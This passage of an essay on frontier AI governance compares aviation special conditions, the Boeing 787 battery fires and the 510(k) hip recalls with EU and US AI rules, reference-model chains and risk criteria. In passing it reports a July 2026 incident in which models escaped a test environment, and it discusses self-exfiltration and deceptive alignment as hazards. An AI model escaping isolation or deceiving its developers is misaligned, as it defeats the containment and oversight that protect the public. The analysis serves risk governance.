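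Railway and offshore companies make most of these judgements themselves, but in American aviation the regulator writes a new rule for the design. Under section 21.16 of eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues *special conditions* if it finds that its safety standards are inadequate or inappropriate for an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual design feature". These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations.

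This gives the manufacturer a standard to meet before approval, and the existing rules are a benchmark for how strict that standard should be. The regulator must also understand the new technology well enough to write the rule and judge whether the manufacturer has met it.

The Boeing 787 shows how difficult the second task can be. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the American accident investigation agency, recounts that Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA found that its battery rules did not sufficiently address the ways in which these could fail. It had little experience of them in commercial aircraft, so it looked at problems reported by makers of phones and electric vehicles. In 2006 it warned that the batteries were more prone than older types to *thermal runaway*, in which a cell's temperature and pressure rise in a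 way that sustains itself. It proposed special conditions in April 2007 and issued them that September. There were nine:

1. The cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during all but extremely unlikely failures of the systems that charge and monitor them.
2. The design must prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.
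3. Explosive or toxic gases must not build up to hazardous levels in the aircraft.
4. The installation must meet the existing rules on fires involving flammable fluids.
5. Leaking corrosive fluids or gases must not damage nearby structures or equipment badly enough to cause a major failure.
6. The installation must prevent hazardous effects from the greatest heat that a short circuit could produce.
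7. The aircraft must control charging automatically, and disconnect the battery from its charging source if it overheats or fails.
8. If safe flight depends on the battery, the crew must receive a warning when its charge is too low.
9. The maintenance instructions must cover capacity checks and the storage of spare batteries.

### The Boeing 787 battery

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed smoke with fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. It required the probability of a battery emitting smoke to be below 1 in 10 million, and estimated that a cell would *vent*, or release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing concluded that overcharging was the only known failure that could cause a fire, and added protections against it. It concluded that an internal short circuit would make one cell vent smoke without spreading to its neighbours.

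On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The passengers and crew had left, and one firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Cells had vented in both cases. The 787 fleet had flown for less than 52,000 hours, and each aircraft carried two batteries of this model. Boeing's estimate therefore implied about 0.01 venting events by then.

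The estimate relied on about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells made by the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. GS Yuasa concluded that the industrial and aircraft cells would have similar uses and environments. But the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing them, even though only the aircraft batteries would experience changes in altitude. In railway terms, the industrial cells were a reference system, and nobody had properly shown that they met the conditions on operation and environment.

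The belief that a failure would not spread rested on one documented test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell in a development battery. The cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. GS Yuasa did not repeat the test on other batteries, and ran it at a typical flight temperature rather than the battery's maximum of 70°C. The battery also differed from the final design and was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft. The companies told investigators that they had done other nail tests at battery level, but no records were available.

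These details affected the result. After the incidents, the NTSB arranged a test on an ungrounded battery at 70°C, and the failure spread to every cell. Japan's safety board tested three batteries. The failure spread in both grounded ones, including one at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one.

The FAA had identified this danger five years earlier and prohibited it in the second special condition, but failed to make Boeing show that the design met the condition. The NTSB found that Boeing had not explicitly stated or justified its assumption that a failure would stay in one cell. The assumption does not appear in the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA either. None of the agreed documents traced each special condition to the relevant assumptions, safety requirements and test results. As a result, neither the FAA's engineers nor the Boeing staff authorised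 to act for the FAA noticed that no certification test covered thermal runaway.

Boeing had said that it was using a draft FAA guide. The guide advises that if a company can't fully justify data or assumptions on which safety depends, "extra conservatism should be built into either the analysis or the design". Following this advice, Boeing could have assumed that the failure would spread and designed the battery to contain it.

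The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet after the second incident. The redesigned battery had better insulation between its cells, which made a failure less likely to spread. Boeing also put the battery in a stainless steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, a protection that the special conditions did not require. The enclosure was meant to protect the aircraft from heat and smoke if a failure spread between cells despite the insulation.

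## Which AI rules exist, and when may a developer extend them by analogy?

The FAA could write special conditions for the 787's battery because its existing rules already set the level of safety an aircraft had to meet. An AI developer that wants to reason from existing rules must first check whether those rules also set one. Some rules set a level of safety, such as a maximum failure rate. Others prescribe a process, such as testing a model before release, or only require a company to publish a policy and follow it.

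As of December 2026, frontier developers have to consider the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an American executive order. They can also use voluntary guidance from ISO, the international standards organisation, and NIST, the American government's standards agency.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it sets | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
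| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since August 2026 | A process: test, assess, mitigate, report, secure | No test for how much risk may remain |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | A detailed process, and nearly a level for security | Companies define their own risk tiers |
| California, SB 53 | In force | A duty to publish and follow one's own policy, and to report incidents | Defines catastrophic risk, but not how unlikely it must be |
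| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | The same point |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | No minimum standard for the policy |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In effect | Voluntary government access before release | No published criteria for stopping a release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A management process that auditors can certify | Organisations choose their own risk criteria |
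| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A process | Leaves the tolerable level of risk to the user |

### What the rules leave to the developer

The EU has the strongest published powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions about their safety incidents and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

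These powers do not supply the missing level of safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office is enforcing definitions that companies partly write themselves. A better source could eventually be a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Under the EU AI Act, companies may rely on the code only until the EU publishes such a standard. A company that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, whereas following the code gives no such presumption.

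The Act's exclusion of research models may also be narrower than it looks. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases publicly. A developer should therefore get legal advice before assuming that no rule covers an internal model.

The code's rules on theft come closest to setting a level. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must protect against outside attackers roughly comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An auditor could test this by hiring such a team to try to break in. The chapter sets no comparable level for misuse or loss of control. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate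 biological risk, and that their different methods and baselines make the results difficult to compare.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) uses numerical thresholds to define which dangers a company's policy must address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law does not limit how likely such an incident may be, so a company could comply whether it accepted a 1% chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

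The other two states use the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act follows California's approach.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company could still pass the audit by keeping every promise in a weak policy. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also distinguishes complying with a policy from having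 an adequate one, and notes that the state laws do not guarantee adequacy.

The federal position is harder to describe because much of it is unpublished. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the June executive order as voluntary preclearance, yet ARI reports that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This power may stop a dangerous release, but developers cannot reason from it by analogy. Unless officials explain what worried them about one model, a developer cannot tell whether its next model has the same features.

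ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, audit itself and assess its risks against criteria that it chooses. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Some of the rules are therefore circular. For example, California requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but these standards leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer.

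Developers can therefore use analogy to extend good procedures and specific safeguards to new cases, but not to determine an acceptable level of risk, because none of these rules sets one.

### Four tests for a sound analogy

Before using an analogy, a developer should check whether the rule already covers the case. The code's safety and security chapter calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading its measures in light of their aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this approach to the rules on who within a company is responsible for risk, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then turning to the surrounding text and related law, and then to the purpose. If the words cannot reasonably cover the case even when read this way, the developer needs an analogy.

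A developer may extend a rule to a case outside its wording if the case shares the features that explain the rule. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer uses more efficient methods to train an equally capable model with half that amount, the law does not apply. But computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and ARI notes that better algorithms make it an imperfect one. The new model has the capability that makes the rule worthwhile, so the developer has a good reason to apply its safety policy to that model too.

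Four tests follow from the methods that accountants and engineers use:

1. *Same hazard.* The rule and the new case concern the same kind of harm, on a similar scale.
2. *Same route to harm.* The harm would happen through similar steps, so the rule's safeguards would interrupt them.
3. *Same ability to detect and reverse.* The developer could notice and undo a failure at least as easily as in the cases the rule was written for.
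4. *All relevant parts together.* The developer borrows every part of the rule that bears on the new case, including the expensive parts.

For example, the code requires developers to keep a register of every copy of a model's unreleased parameters, encrypt them, and limit who can access them. Suppose a company also has a file of biologists' detailed answers about making pathogens, which it uses to grade a model's answers. These rules do not cover the file because it contains no parameters. But the analogy is sound, because a thief could steal the file in much the same way as parameters, use it to help someone make a weapon, and keep a copy that nobody can recall. The company should adopt the register and access limits as well as the encryption, because encryption does not stop an employee who has permission to open the file from stealing its contents.

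OpenAI's accident in July 2026 shows why the route to harm matters. It involved a cyberattack, which developers try to prevent in released models by filtering users' requests. Those filters would have done nothing in July, because the models themselves got out of a test environment. The code's rule on *self-exfiltration*, which means a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage, is a closer match. For this, the code prescribes a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs. The models in July did something different once they got out, but both self-exfiltration and the July accident depend on a failure of isolation.

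The second test also rules out using an exemption from the code's security rules to justify releasing a weaker model without misuse filters. The exemption covers any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Filters may be unnecessary against criminals who can run the downloadable model themselves, but those who can't would use the company's convenient app instead. The availability of other models also does nothing to prevent harm that starts with the model's own behaviour.

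Developers should demand stronger evidence before extending an exemption than before extending a safeguard, because a mistaken exemption removes protection, while an unnecessary safeguard wastes money and may annoy users. A developer needs only a plausible analogy to apply its safety policy to a model below SB 53's computing threshold, but a developer that uses an analogy to skip a safety check should be able to show in writing that the analogy passes all four tests.

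### When the code accepts a comparison with an earlier model

The EU code has its own form of analogy, which lets a developer skip some work on a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains and plans to release three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has few specific duties left for them. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template that companies may copy, has a section for such comparisons.

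The developer then need not have independent experts test the new model before release or give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. It may also be able to skip updating its report to the AI Office every six months and publishing a summary of that report. It must still identify the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and justify to the AI Office the comparison it relies on.

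The older model must first qualify as a *safe reference model* for the risk in question:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics". The chapter assumes this for a company's own models, whereas a competitor's model will rarely qualify.
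- The developer has "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario".
- Its scores on short benchmarks, both for general ability and for the specific risk, are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
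- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

These conditions cover the hazard and the route to harm fairly well. The developer must compare one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for biology but not for hacking. If the rules had applied to Anthropic in May 2025, it could not have relied on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to assess Claude Opus 4's biological risk, because Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a closer case because its gains were more modest, but Anthropic would still have had to show that they did not materially increase the risk.

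The chapter also compares single versions of models. An assessment of Claude Fable 5, which has filters for hacking and biology, therefore could not cover Claude Mythos 5, which lacks them. This matters because, as GovAI notes, companies have considered trusted access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases in their biological evaluations.

The conditions are weaker on detection and reversal. They cover capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, but not how the developer distributes the model. If a developer runs the reference model on its own servers but publishes the new model's parameters, nobody can withdraw the new model, even if the two have identical scores. The requirements to consider different scenarios and "other reasonable grounds" should prevent the developer from calling the two models similar, but a direct question about distribution would be harder to overlook.

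The benchmark condition depends on the quality of the tests, even though it looks objective. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues cite research in which general ability and scale explained much of the variation in safety scores. They also distinguish fixed benchmarks from the expert attacks that a proper risk assessment needs. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) adds that public test questions may end up in training data, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If the older model had seen the questions and the new one had not, the older model's inflated score could hide a real increase in ability.

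A benchmark that has become too easy causes a similar problem. If both models answer 99% of the questions correctly, their scores are equal even if one model is far more capable. Anthropic found that many of its tests had become too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that relies on the benchmark condition should therefore show that the test could have detected a dangerous difference.

The exception for older models is also a compromise. It was practical in 2025, because the code was so new that no company could have completed an assessment under it. But it lets a model serve as a reference without ever having gone through the full process, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The developer may lack such grounds simply because the model hasn't been tested enough.

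### Can a copy become the next original?

Suppose a company fully assesses model A, then releases B because B is similar to A. Can it release C because C is similar to B? The chapter does not expressly answer this.

The stricter reading, under which B cannot serve as a reference model, is better. A reference model must have completed the full assessment process, and the code's wording implies that B has not. If A later stops being a safe reference, the company must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's assessment or find another reference within six months. The purpose of the chapter also supports the stricter reading, since B's shorter assessment provides less evidence about risk. A company with a deadline could still defend the looser reading by arguing that B completed the assessment in the shorter form that the code permits, and that the AI Office received its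 report.

The choice matters because small differences accumulate. Suppose A scores 50% on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and the company treats increases of up to two percentage points as negligible. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, the tenth model after A scores 70%, and the company has allowed this large increase in ability without a full assessment because each step counted as negligible.

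A chain would also slow down corrections. If A turned out to be unsafe, the company would have six months to reassess B. If B then failed, the company might claim another six months for C, which could leave C with an incomplete assessment for a year. The company must still restrict or withdraw a model if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, but it may not discover that they are until it does the missing assessment work.

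### The metal-on-metal hip

American law permits long chains of analogy for medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

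A device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears in this way can become the predicate for another. Devices already on the market when the system began in May 1976 can also be predicates, although the FDA had not systematically assessed their safety. The EU code's exception for models released before July 2025 has the same weakness.

Manufacturers have a strong incentive to use comparisons. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court cited an average FDA review time of 20 hours for a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval application. The shorter review makes sense for a small change to a well-understood device, but is harder to justify for a combination of features that nobody has tested together.

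In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, without requiring a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), traced its predicates back through 95 devices over more than five decades. They included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many patients needed another operation.

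The ASR XL had a shallow cup, which made wear more sensitive to the angle at which the surgeon placed it. As the metal surfaces rubbed, they could release cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010, along with a related resurfacing device that it sold outside the United States. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one of the two. DePuy reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a second operation within five years. Under British guidance at the time, 10% over ten years was acceptable.

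The case shows that a regulator can accept a long series of comparisons without establishing that the latest device is safe. One failure cannot establish how often this happens, especially since people chose to investigate this hip because it had failed. Many cleared devices work well. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found more broadly that clearance was not a determination that a device was safe or effective, because the original predicates had not been systematically assessed and later reviews mostly tested equivalence. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval applications for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

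The 95 devices formed a branching family tree, which suggests another danger, that a manufacturer with several predicates may take one feature from each and never show that the combination is safe. An AI developer could do the same by comparing its model's abilities with one earlier model and its safeguards with another. The EU code's conditions refer to a single reference model for each risk, so a developer should have to satisfy all the conditions for a given risk with the same reference model.

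### A fixed ancestor and a chain of one

To prevent this, the developer should compare every new model with a fixed ancestor that has completed the full assessment for the relevant risk without using any exemptions. The developer may rely on that assessment to release several models, but none of them can become the reference for another. In the example above, the first model after A would pass with a score of 52%, and the second would fail with 54%. The company would then have to assess the second model fully, after which that model could become the new ancestor.

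This still allows the saving that Campos describes. The assessments of Sonnet and Haiku can both rely on the Opus assessment, because each model is only one step from a full assessment. The company should also add up changes in things other than test scores, such as new tools, longer periods of unsupervised work and wider access. The railway rule on combined changes has the same purpose.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a version of this approach. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. Triggers included a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and six months' worth of accumulated improvements from further training and better ways of using the model. Because each model was compared with the last one to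 be comprehensively assessed, a series of small upgrades could not postpone the next assessment indefinitely.

Using a fixed ancestor makes full assessments more frequent, which may be expensive when a company releases a new model every few months. The expense falls mainly on models that are more capable than any the company has assessed, for which an old assessment provides the least evidence. The company could reduce the expense by reassessing only the risks that have changed, but it should not do so by allowing a second link in the chain, because the same argument about cost would then support a third.

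The ancestor's assessment must also still be credible. As with a railway reference system, the developer should ask whether the ancestor would pass today. For example, OpenAI could not reasonably use an older model as a reference for long unsupervised work if it had assessed that model only with the tests that proved inadequate in July 2026.

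## What can guide a decision when no rule is close enough?

When no accounting standard was similar enough to the disputed tax deposit, the committee used the Conceptual Framework's definition of an asset to reach an answer. A developer that can't find a sound analogy needs an equivalent framework. It would have five parts, and frontier AI has agreed versions of only some of them.

| Part | Accounting | Frontier AI |
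|---|---|---|
| Objective | Give investors and lenders useful information | Broad agreement on preventing severe harm |
| What counts | Definitions of assets and liabilities | Several definitions of severe harm, with different thresholds |
| Boundary | The company or group that reports | No agreed boundary for the system |
| Criterion | Tests for when to record an item | No agreed test for how much risk is acceptable |
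| Uncertainty | Neutral estimates, made with caution | A safety margin under the EU code, with no stated size |

The safety objective depends on the criterion for tolerable risk. ISO Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) explains that the guide bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society", but that engineers cannot apply those values directly as a criterion.

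Definitions of severe harm differ by more than a factor of ten. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the Californian and EU definitions, which is a sensible way to avoid inventing another one.

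An AI system is harder to define than a company's accounts. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI risk, points out that risk depends on the data, computing power and conditions of use as well as the model. A developer therefore has to include the safeguards, the tools and the people with access when defining the system.

The most serious gap is the lack of a criterion for acceptable risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) observes that the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a "high-risk" system to be acceptable but does not define "acceptable". Developers have not defined it themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance because its policy promised "appropriate" or "acceptable" risk without stating the most it would accept.

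### One model, four kinds of criterion

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its experts estimate the yearly chance, anywhere in the world, of an attack that kills 10,000 people. All of these figures are invented:

- 10 in 10,000 if there were no AI models
- 18 in 10,000 if this were the only AI model
- 20 in 10,000 with the models already on the market
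- 21 in 10,000 with those models and the new one

The experts also estimate a 6 in 10,000 chance that somebody carries out such an attack using the new model. In five of those six cases, the attacker would otherwise have succeeded with another model, so the total rises by only 1 in 10,000.

An **absolute limit** caps the chance of a given harm, whatever other companies do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If the company allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack using its model, the model would fail.

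An absolute limit is easy to state in advance and does not loosen when a competitor behaves badly, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently parts have failed, whereas numerical estimates for frontier AI often come from expert opinion, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If experts estimate a risk of 6 in 10,000 and are wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be 0.6 in 10,000, which would be within the limit, or 60 in 10,000.

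Some proposals limit *expected harm*, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. *CENTRY* divides a budget of expected harm among the components of a system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) would sort systems into tiers by expected harm and specify the safeguards for each tier in advance. Using expected harm lets a company compare very different dangers, but it treats a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000 people the same as a 1 in a million chance of killing 100 million. *Acceptable Misalignment* rejects that equivalence, arguing that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

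A stricter version is the red line, which prohibits an outcome altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. A ban on building a weapon is fairly clear, but a ban on giving "meaningful uplift" to someone else who builds one is unclear because the phrase sets no numerical threshold.

**As low as reasonably practicable.** Under this test, which offshore companies already use, a company must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a better filter would cost $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of an attack using the company's model from 6 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Most of the attackers it stopped would switch to other models, so the worldwide chance of an attack would fall by only 0.5 in 10,000. If an attack would kill 10,000 people,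 the filter would save half a life a year on average. If the company values a life at $10 million, the benefit is $5 million a year, a quarter of the filter's cost.

Whether the company must buy the filter depends on the word "grossly". *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) omits that word and defines the principle as reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefits. Under that definition, the company could reject a filter that costs four times its benefit. It would have to buy the same filter if it treated costs as grossly disproportionate only once they reached ten times the benefit.

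The test's main advantage is that it still requires improvements from a company that is already below its limit. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) preferred it to the European Commission's draft duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", which would have made the amount of risk society must bear depend on a vaguely defined state of the art. Courts also have long experience of judging what is reasonable.

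But the test needs an upper limit on risk alongside it. Otherwise, a company could accept a terrible risk simply because reducing it was expensive. The result also depends on which attacks the company counts, even if none of the estimates change. At $100 million, the filter would cost 20 times its benefit to the world, but only twice its benefit if the company counted every attack through its own model that the filter prevented.

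**Marginal risk** is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If the company allows its model to add a risk of at most 2 in 10,000, the model passes when compared with the existing market, where it adds 1 in 10,000, but fails when compared with a world without AI, where it would add 8 in 10,000.

There are good reasons to measure risk this way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are too rare to give good evidence about absolute risk, but a comparison can be meaningful even if the underlying probabilities are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AI systems that replace an existing process, since the correct answers needed to measure the errors of either are often delayed, expensive or unknowable. A company can also use marginal risk to judge how much good it would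 do by holding back.

Comparing a system's risk with a baseline works less well for dangers that AI creates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baselines from historical rates and past incidents, but notes that loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. A comparison made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheaply available, but warns that users can later remove its protections through further training.

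**Capability thresholds.** Most developers use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for its risk. Suppose the company's threshold is reached when novices using the model complete half of a set of laboratory planning tasks. If they complete 40%, the model passes without extra safeguards.

A company can measure this before release without estimating how many terrorists there are. But the threshold therefore ignores the number of capable attackers, which affects the risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when the threshold isn't tied to a specific harm.

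Crossing a threshold also doesn't settle whether a developer should proceed. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds, one that identifies a dangerous ability and then one that determines whether the safeguards make it acceptable to proceed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't give staff a criterion for what is sufficient.

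| Criterion | Invented requirement | The model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack using this model | 6, fails |
| Reasonably practicable | Adopt safeguards costing up to ten times their benefit | Fails until the company adds the filter |
| Marginal risk, existing market | Add at most 2 in 10,000 | 1, passes |
| Marginal risk, no AI | Add at most 2 in 10,000 | 8, fails |
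| Capability threshold | Novices complete fewer than 50% of tasks | 40%, passes |

A company should choose its criterion before it sees these results. If it chooses afterwards, it can give a respectable reason for either releasing the model or holding it back.

### How a moving baseline lets total risk rise

Suppose companies release 20 more models like this one, each adding 1 in 10,000 compared with the market at the time. Every release passes the marginal test, but the total rises from 20 to 40 in 10,000, four times its level without AI.

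The total rises faster if the allowance is a percentage. Going from 20 to 21 in 10,000 is an increase of 5%, and 20 successive increases of 5% bring the total to about 53 in 10,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk.

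Comparing every model with a fixed earlier model limits drift within one company, but it does not solve this problem, because the increases come from many companies. Companies also do not always state which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about whether they compared a model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

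Some policies use competitors as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to this idea in some form by October 2025. OpenAI's version lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

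These conditions are serious but hard to meet. A company seldom knows all of a competitor's safeguards. Even if it did, total risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the other model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

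When the danger is very large, a marginal risk figure can be badly misleading. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept for excusing unacceptable risks, and a commenter in the discussion of it imagines three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If these are risks of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) with all three developers and 96% with only two. Each company could truthfully claim that it adds about 3 percentage points, even though its own risk of causing a catastrophe is 80%.

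The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a date and cap the total. The Frontier Model Forum objects that this could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. The objection is fair if one company has to enforce the cap alone. Its restraint may not bring down a total that is already too high, and only a government could limit everyone at once. But the company can still report the increase over both today's market and the fixed baseline, so that readers notice when the total is rising.

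The criteria can also work together. The company can use a capability threshold to decide when to do a full assessment, an absolute limit to rule out the worst risks, and the practicability test to reduce those that remain. Marginal risk is useful evidence about what a release would change, but it should not override the limit.

Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to combine a model's biological, cyber and other risks into one judgement, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. They also point out that in aviation the regulator, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI developer that sets its own limit on risk gains from setting it high, while most of the people exposed to the risk have no say.

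### What a safety case adds

A safety case is an argument that a criterion, a statement of what has to be true, has been met. Feakins and colleagues, whose background is in safety engineering and law, say the developer should first define the system and its context, list the events that could cause harm, remove the hazards it can, and reduce the rest. It should record what it did about the *residual risk*, the risk that remains, and a named owner should decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

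The argument then runs from a general claim down to the evidence. In one example, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two dangers: the system could help with weapons of mass destruction, or it could show *deceptive alignment*, meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after release.

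For the invented model, a safety case built on the absolute limit might look like this:

1. *Claim.* The chance of an attack using this model is at most 1 in 10,000 a year.
2. *Development.* The company removed detailed work on pathogens from the training data, and tests show what the model can still do.
3. *Deployment.* Without the better filter, the chance is 6 in 10,000, so the filter must stop at least five in six of the attackers who would otherwise succeed.
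4. *After release.* Monitoring finds new ways around the filter quickly enough for the company to block them before anyone can complete a weapon.
5. *Residual risk.* A named executive accepts the 1 in 10,000 that remains.

The third step contains what engineers call a *derived safety requirement*, a specific demand on one part of the system that follows from the overall criterion. The requirement also determines what evidence is relevant. A filter that blocks 99% of ordinary test questions might still stop fewer than five in six determined attackers, so the company needs results from skilled people trying to defeat the filter. Under the marginal test, the company would need different evidence, mainly about what attackers could do with other models.

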